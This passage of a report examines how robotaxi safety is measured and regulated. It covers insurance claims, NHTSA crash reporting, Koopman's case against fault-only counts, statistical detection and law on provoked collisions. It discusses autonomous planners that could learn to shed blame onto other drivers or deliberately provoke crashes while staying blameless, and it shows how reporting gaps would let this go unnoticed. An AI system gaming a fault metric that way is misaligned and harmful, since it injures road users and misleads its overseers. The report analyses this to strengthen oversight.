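The insurance comparisons give Waymo better results than the crash counts do. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and, as Waymo reports, found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims at all. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the follow-up, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities:

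| Comparison group | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Newest human-driven vehicles | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

All four differences are statistically significant. The second row matters because newer cars have better driver-assistance systems, which makes them a harder standard to beat.

These are third-party claims, in which someone else seeks compensation for damage or injury that the insured vehicle allegedly caused. A driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi usually has a weak case for compensation. The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo vehicles seldom cause harm for which Waymo is liable, but very weak evidence of how often other people crash into them. If a fleet started braking needlessly, it could be hit from behind more often with almost no change in its claims record.

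Teoh and colleagues judged from the company's written account of each crash whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, they answered "yes" for 5, "maybe" for 5 and "no" for 54. Counting only the "yes" and "maybe" crashes would cut Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 0.2 crashes per million miles.

Among front-to-rear crashes across all companies, the automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in about 6%, but the researchers judged it possibly or probably the primary contributor in 13%. They therefore assigned some responsibility to automated vehicles that had not hit the other vehicle, which an RSS-style rule would rarely do.

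However, this kind of coding depends on what the companies write. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts and checked the results against the reported points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of these the same way from the companies' accounts. Jang therefore relied on the contact points for the main result. Contact points cannot show why a car braked, though. The written account would normally include the reason, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of the accounts.

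### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied to US companies since 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. As written, it includes third-party collisions, because a vehicle can be involved without being hit if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's crash by steering, braking, accelerating or in some other way.

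A company must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a strike on a vulnerable road user, whichever vehicle this happens to. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something.

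Minor hits from behind therefore no longer have to be reported. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, says the agency wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle strikes a stationary automated one. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to these crashes but expects the serious cases, consumer complaints and media reports to be enough. The filter also removes minor hits on a vehicle that was braking, the situation most relevant to this report.

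The duty to report starts when the company has notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a news report, a lawsuit or an unverified allegation is enough. But somebody must connect the crash to the automated vehicle. In the three-car example, the driver in the middle would probably mention the car that stopped suddenly, but the last driver may never have seen it. If a crash happens farther back in the traffic, perhaps nobody will make the connection.

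Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which its vehicle made no contact, even those it has reported to NHTSA. The exclusion is sound because police databases do not list vehicles that made no contact, so there is no human rate to compare with, and including these crashes would unfairly raise Waymo's rate. But it also means that third-party collisions cannot affect the published result.

| Crash | Liability claims against the fleet | Waymo's published comparison | Federal reporting order |
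|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle at fault | Usually counted | Counted if there was contact | Covered, except some minor cases |
| Another driver at fault for hitting the ego vehicle | Usually missing | Counted | Covered if serious or above $1,000 |
| Third-party collision | Usually missing | Missing | Covered if serious or above $1,000 and the company has notice |

The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and could change these limits when it does. In the 2026 notice, it rejected proposals to collect data on near misses, because of the burden on companies.

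### The dispute over blame

Phil Koopman argues that a safety record must include crashes for which the robotaxi is blameless. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly, or harder than people do. Drivers used to following humans keep running into it. None of the crashes is the robotaxi's fault, yet its total crash rate is twice that of human drivers. Koopman asks whether anyone would want to ride in it.

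Koopman also warns that vehicles might "actively shed blame onto other road users". Even if every car were a robotaxi, he writes, machine learning could get better at avoiding blame without reducing total harm. He gives no example of a system that has learned to do this. The nearest evidence is the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which an attacker learned to cause crashes that were mainly the victim's fault. But the outcome Koopman describes doesn't require a hostile goal, because a company that chose between software versions by their at-fault crashes would favour any change that moved blame to other drivers, including unintended changes.

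He also objects to how blame is assigned. The company holds the sensor data and has a strong incentive to blame somebody else. Court cases take years, and settlements usually include no admission of fault. An injured pedestrian may be unable to find a lawyer if little money is at stake. Blame can also be shared. In one crash he describes, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding oncoming car, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The company pointed out that the other driver was mostly at fault, but that did not make the turn safe.

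One argument for counting only at-fault crashes is that a company should not lose public trust over crashes it did not cause. Koopman lists others: robotaxi sensors provide better evidence about blame than is available for most crashes, insurers already keep records based on blame, and there might be far fewer crashes if all cars were robotaxis and none was ever at fault, which resembles the utopia result of RSS. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026) raises a related objection on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd, that the reporting order's definition of a crash includes many events manufacturers cannot influence, but NHTSA kept the definition.

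At-fault counts also have a statistical advantage. Suppose Waymo halved the ten crashes to which its vehicles were possibly or probably the main contributor. Its total would fall by 8%, from 64 to 59, which is too small a change to distinguish from random variation in the crashes other people caused. An at-fault count would show the improvement much sooner because it includes only the crashes the company is assumed to control. That assumption is nearly true for a parked car, but a moving car can also affect whether other drivers hit it by when and how hard it brakes.

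Koopman proposes tracking both total harm per mile, regardless of blame, and at-fault crashes. Comparing the two would show whether robotaxis had made traffic safer or had only shifted blame to human drivers. He thinks the at-fault measure needs work first, including independent and transparent review, rules for shared blame and unresolved cases, and some way to reward defensive driving and discourage blame shedding.

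His method of counting deaths shows a limit of this proposal. To avoid counting the same death several times, he divides each one equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's total was then 0.47, made up of a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash. He considered this roughly comparable to human drivers at around 100 million miles, but thought there was far too little data to be confident. A reader replied that about half of an average driver's fatal crashes are somebody else's fault, so even a perfect driver would accumulate about 0.6 deaths over that distance. By that measure, the reader argued, Waymo was closer to perfect than to average. The reader assumed that no driver can change the rate of blameless crashes, which is the point in dispute.

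If a robotaxi provokes a collision between other vehicles but is not hit itself, it is not counted as one of the vehicles in the crash, so the collision would add nothing to robotaxis' share of crashes. Koopman suggests that deaths per head of population may be an even better measure, and this would include deaths from such collisions. But the fleets are still too small for the effect to be visible. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo vehicles drove about 0.02% as many miles as humans did. If they had provoked third-party crashes at the same rate per mile as humans crash, the regional total would have risen by only about 0.02%.

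### How many miles it would take to notice

In this invented example, whose starting figures are close to Waymo's, a robotaxi company updates its software. The vehicles now cause half as many crashes, but they also brake needlessly more often, and twice as many drivers hit them from behind. The company is never at fault for these rear-end collisions.

Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the crash rates per million miles before and after the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the fleet must drive about $M$ million miles in each period:

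$$M=\frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)^2}$$

| What is counted | Before, per million miles | After, per million miles | Miles needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault crashes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 235 million |
| Hits from behind, other driver at fault | 0.25 | 0.50 | 94 million |
| Other crashes, others at fault | 0.85 | 0.85 | No change to detect |
| All crashes | 1.30 | 1.45 | 960 million |

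The company could truthfully announce that its at-fault crashes had halved, even though its total crash rate had risen by 12%. The total would still be 64% below the human rate of 4.06, so the problem would be visible only in a comparison with the fleet's own past rate.

Waymo's mileage grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, detecting the rise in total crashes would take nearly five years after the update, by which time there would have been about 240 additional hits from behind. Counting hits from behind separately would reveal the rise in about six months, after about 24 additional crashes. If the braking also provoked third-party collisions, those would not appear in any of the rows.

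Real data would be harder to interpret. The formula assumes that routes, traffic and reporting rules stay the same, but fleets expand into new cities and update their software often. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because dividing the miles into smaller groups makes differences harder to find. This is reasonable for estimating Waymo's overall effect on safety, but it would make it harder to notice if the latest version were worse.

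Minor crashes could give an earlier warning. Of the 262 front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 53 were serious enough that someone might have called the police. If minor crashes rose in the same proportion as the more serious ones, counting all of them would reduce the 94 million miles to about 19 million. Companies no longer have to report some of these minor crashes. It is unclear how many, because even a light bump can damage expensive sensors and push the cost above $1,000.

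A misdirected planner could also provoke collisions sparingly. If it behaved badly on only a tenth of the fleet's miles, the rate of hits from behind would rise from 0.25 to 0.275 per million miles, and detecting this would take about 6.6 billion miles in each period. Braking records would probably reveal the change sooner, because hard braking is far more common than crashes, as the Cruise data show, but the standing order requires reports only after a crash.

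## How the law treats drivers who provoke collisions

When one car runs into the back of another, insurers and courts usually start by blaming the rear driver, as RSS does. But some drivers brake in order to be hit, out of anger or for insurance money. To deal with them, the law lets evidence about the front driver overturn the assumption that the rear driver is at fault.

### The presumption against the rear driver

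Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. In *Colletta P. Clampitt v. D.J. Spencer Sales* (2001, available on Justia), the state's supreme court wrote that the presumption "arises out of necessity" when the front driver sues. The front driver knows that somebody hit the car but seldom knows why, so the court leaves the explanation to the rear driver.

A sudden stop ahead counts as an adequate explanation for a rear-end collision only if it was also unexpected, according to the law firm Rumberger in *The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*. An arbitrary stop on a highway qualifies, but a stop at a junction because somebody has run a red light does not, since following drivers should be ready for it. NHTSA applied a similar idea in its letter to Zoox.

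*Birge v. Charron* (Labarga, 2012), a Florida Supreme Court case, closely resembles the pointless stop in the braking examples. Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle that ran into the back of Warren Birge's car. According to Pichoff, the car was travelling at 35 mph on a road with no traffic or signals in its way when it suddenly stopped. The trial court ruled for Birge without a trial because it thought the presumption against the motorcyclist settled the matter. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the presumption disappears once there is evidence from which a jury could find that the front driver was also negligent and helped cause the crash. The jury then divides the fault.

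The court applied the same principle in a second case. Counsel Stack's *Cevallos v. Rideout* records that a lower court had barred a rear driver from claiming anything unless she could show that she had not been negligent at all. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, which was nearly the same as the one RSS uses.

New York is stricter with the driver behind. In a case reported in New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant's Allegation Plaintiff's Vehicle Stopped Suddenly for No Apparent Reason*, an appeals court held the rear driver liable despite the claim that the car ahead had stopped for no apparent reason. But the court left open whether the front driver had also been negligent, a finding that could reduce the damages.

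Both states therefore use comparative fault, in which each party bears a share of the loss. Suppose a follower suffers $100,000 of damage and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the driver who braked. In New York the follower recovers $30,000. The follower would have recovered the same amount in Florida in 2012, but since 2023 Florida has denied compensation to most claimants who bear more than half the fault. A blameless passenger like Charron could still recover the front driver's share in either state. Under RSS, a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason always bears none of the fault.

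Florida's comparative-fault statute, which divides damages according to fault, does not apply to claims based on an intentional tort, meaning a deliberate wrong. A driver proven to have braked in order to be hit therefore generally cannot reduce the damages he owes by arguing that the vehicle behind was following too closely.

Under English criminal law, driving without reasonable consideration for others is an offence even if no collision results. The Crown Prosecution Service lists braking without good cause as an example.

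### Causing a crash without touching anyone

A driver can be liable for a crash without being in it. Lawyers usually divide causation into two requirements. The driver's conduct must be a factual cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning the link is close enough for the law to attach liability. Another person's intervening mistake does not break that link if the conduct was risky because someone might make that kind of mistake.

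Two decisions of the English Court of Appeal show how far a driver who negligently obstructs a road is liable for a crash that another driver then causes. In *Rouse v Squires* (1973), a lorry driver negligently jackknifed across a motorway. Another lorry driver noticed the obstruction too late, ran into a vehicle that had stopped at the scene and killed a man who was helping there. The court put a quarter of the fault on the first driver. In *Wright v Lodge* (1993), a woman's car broke down on a dual carriageway in fog, and she did not push it off the road. A lorry hit the car at about 60 mph, crossed to the other carriageway and struck more vehicles. The court held her 10% to blame for her own passenger's injuries, but not liable to the people on the other carriageway, because the lorry had reached them only through its driver's recklessness.

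In the three-car example, the last driver was only 0.8 seconds behind the car ahead. Following that closely is careless but common, so a court would probably see it as closer to *Rouse* than to *Wright*. If the ego vehicle's stop was negligent, its operator could be liable for a share of a collision between two other cars, which has no equivalent in RSS.

A claimant still has to identify the vehicle that provoked the collision. California's insurance code generally lets people claim for injuries caused by an unidentified driver under their own uninsured-motorist cover only if there was physical contact with that driver's vehicle. The rule guards against claims that invent another vehicle, but it also excludes some people injured in crashes that a driver provoked without contact.

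### Staged crashes

Insurance fraud is the clearest motive for provoking a collision. The UK's Insurance Fraud Bureau, which pools data from insurers, examined 2.7 million motor claims made between October 2019 and the end of 2020. It reported in 2021 that about 170,000 could be linked to suspected "crash for cash" networks. The figure counts suspected fraud, including claims for crashes that never happened, so the number of deliberately provoked collisions must be smaller.

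The bureau looks for people, vehicles, addresses and phone numbers that recur across claims to different insurers. An insurer looking only at its own claims could not see most of these links, and a crash that looks ordinary by itself can look suspicious when compared with related claims.

In an investigation called Operation Sideswipe, federal prosecutors in New Orleans charged more than 60 people over staged collisions with heavy trucks. Participants had told police and insurers that the truck drivers were at fault. The evidence that discredited this account came mostly from outside the crash scene, through connections between people in supposedly separate crashes and guilty pleas by participants, including a lawyer. Measurements of speed and distance could support such a case but would seldom prove it.

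Florida and New York have also made purpose part of the offence, and neither state's offence depends on which vehicle was in front. Florida law forbids anyone to plan or knowingly take part in an intentional crash to make insurance or injury claims. New York's "Alice's Law", from 2019, covers a driver who intentionally causes a collision to further an insurance fraud. It is named after Alice Ross, who died in a crash that a driver staged in Queens in 2003.

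These cases are a limited guide to automated vehicles. Fraudsters stage collisions for money, so investigators can trace their claims, payments and accomplices. A misdirected planner might leave no such evidence, and its operator might not have expected the crash.

### What could stand in for intent

Courts judge a provoked collision afterward, so they have time to ask why the front driver braked, whether it had happened before and what else was going on. RSS only checks limits on motion while the vehicle is driving, and it has no variable for a driver's purpose.

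An envelope could close part of this gap in real time by checking whether anything ahead required the braking, as in the proposal to cap unnecessary braking in front of a close follower. That would account for context, but purpose and pattern are harder to assess in real time because the evidence from repeated crashes comes too late to prevent the earlier ones.

The planner's objective is the nearest thing software has to a written motive. Anyone who read the reward formula for Sagheb and colleagues' simulated car would know that the car had a reason to slow people down. Engineers can also read the reward used to train a neural network, but the network may have learned a different objective. Someone could also tamper with the planner after its last inspection.

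Regulators are still working on root-cause analysis for end-to-end systems, in which a single trained model does most of the driving. In a status update summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan reports that governments and industry regard explainability and root-cause analysis as important for these systems. Japan proposes to explore explainability further as a foundation for root-cause analysis, so a dependable method is probably some way off.

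Logs may be more useful. US tort law counts a result as intended if the person wanted it or knew that it was substantially certain to follow. If a planner predicted that the follower would hit the car, had a gentler option that was safe for everyone ahead, and braked hard anyway, the log would show something close to such knowledge. NHTSA asked Zoox for part of this record, the paths its software had predicted for other road users.

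This works only if the planner makes explicit predictions, the log is intact and somebody keeps the relevant seconds of data. The last condition is a problem when the collision involves only other vehicles. Recommendations for the UN data recorder, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, call for detailed vehicle and sensor data around triggering events such as collisions. A hard stop that makes two other cars crash may not trigger a recording. GlobalAutoRegs also records a discussion of heavy vehicles in which vehicle makers and suppliers argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if the recorder must store the data for several months. Their concern about storage is reasonable, but without that trigger the recorder could miss the hard stop.

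Repeated events across a fleet are the third possible substitute. In an invented example, a fleet's vehicles are followed very closely for 8% of their driving time, and reviewers find 50 hard stops that nothing on the road explains. If the stops were unrelated to close following, about 4 of them would happen with a vehicle close behind. If the reviewers instead find 12, chance alone would produce that many or more in about one of every 2,000 such samples, assuming the stops are independent.

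A result like that would show that the braking depends on who is behind, which no single crash could show. It would not show hostility, since faulty predictions led to similar braking in Cruise and Zoox vehicles. A prosecutor would have to tell a hostile planner from a faulty one, but an engineer trying to limit injuries would need to fix the braking in either case.

### Rules for automated vehicles in Great Britain

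The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

A standard based on fault was among the options. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, whose work led to the Act, considered what "safe enough" should mean and noted that competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents. As the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) recounts, the commissions put forward three possible standards:

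- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver "who does not cause a fault accident";
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The second resembles the RSS promise. The government proposes the first, and its ten draft principles are framed in terms of harm and risk. Vehicles should "avoid or minimise harm" when they respond to hazards, behave in ways that other road users understand, and try to minimise risk to those road users as well as to their own occupants. A pointless emergency stop in front of a close follower would be hard to reconcile with any of these. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence also said that a careful driver drives smoothly, without harsh braking.

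The principles guide the decision whether to authorise a vehicle and do not set limits for each manoeuvre. The government also declined to set a numerical target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results. It has left cyber resilience and explainability to other parts of the regulatory system, although both directly affect whether a planner could become misdirected without anyone noticing. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation on the principles ran until 9 September 2026 and a final version should go before Parliament in 2027.

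The Act's second aim comes closer to a harm bound, because total road safety includes crashes for which the automated vehicle is blameless and crashes that involve no contact with it. But the aim applies to automated vehicles as a group, so a few misdirected planners could do serious damage while the group still made the roads safer.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must generally pay compensation for an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was negligent. The payment is reduced if the injured person was partly to blame. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused and treats causally related accidents together, so it could apply to a third-party collision.

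### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can turn into national law, and a UN Regulation for countries that have agreed to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the UN Regulation, numbered 185 in draft, on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

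Both set the level of a competent and careful human driver as a general concept. The draft technical regulation also says that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that no vehicle could comply with this absolute ban, given blocked sensors, stopping distances and the unpredictable behaviour of others. It asked NHTSA to use a standard of unreasonable risk instead.

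The clause covers a needless stop that leads someone else to crash only if "cause" includes contributing to a collision. If "cause" means being mainly or solely responsible, the clause is a fault rule in other words. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the engineering body SAE that leans towards the wider reading. The manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during the manufacturer's real-world testing or the confirmatory tests for approval. If the system "played a role in causation", the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the factors involved. After approval, in-service monitoring takes over, with regard to the law of the country where the crash happened, which could bring national views of fault back in.

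A British proposal for the older regulation on automated lane keeping is clearer. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarizes it as requiring that the system not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions". If the planner has tracked a car 30 metres behind the vehicle for a minute, a collision caused by an unnecessary stop at 8 m/s² is foreseeable, and braking more gently could prevent it.

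The new regulation also forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. The UK proposed guidance that ordinary interaction, such as joining from a slip road or slowing for a traffic light, is still allowed even though others must adjust their speed. This leaves room for the brisk merging that Mobileye wanted, but stopping in a fast lane for no reason would be hard to justify as ordinary interaction.

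| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover a collision that another driver is responsible for under RSS? |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | Obey limits on distance, acceleration and steering | No |
| Law Commissions' second option | Be as safe as a driver who causes no fault accident | Probably not |
| UK draft principles | Minimise risk and harm to all road users | Yes, when judging whether to authorise a vehicle |
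| Automated Vehicles Act, second aim | Make road safety better overall | Yes, in the total for all vehicles |
| UN technical regulation | Do not cause collisions | Yes, if "cause" includes contributing |

The law is therefore moving towards judging automated vehicles by whether they avoid harm as well as a careful human driver would. How strictly the UN rules apply this standard will depend on how each manufacturer interprets it. Guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose between reference driver models, lists of good behaviours and other approaches, without presuming that any method is better. A reference driver model that only reacts to hazards ahead would never reveal a planner that brakes for no reason, but a list of behaviours that included smooth braking might.

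The UN rules also rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a problem that no fixed set of tests would catch, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer's own account. Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for crash reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged and whether the system had failed or left its approved operating conditions, though none of this information would show why a vehicle braked.
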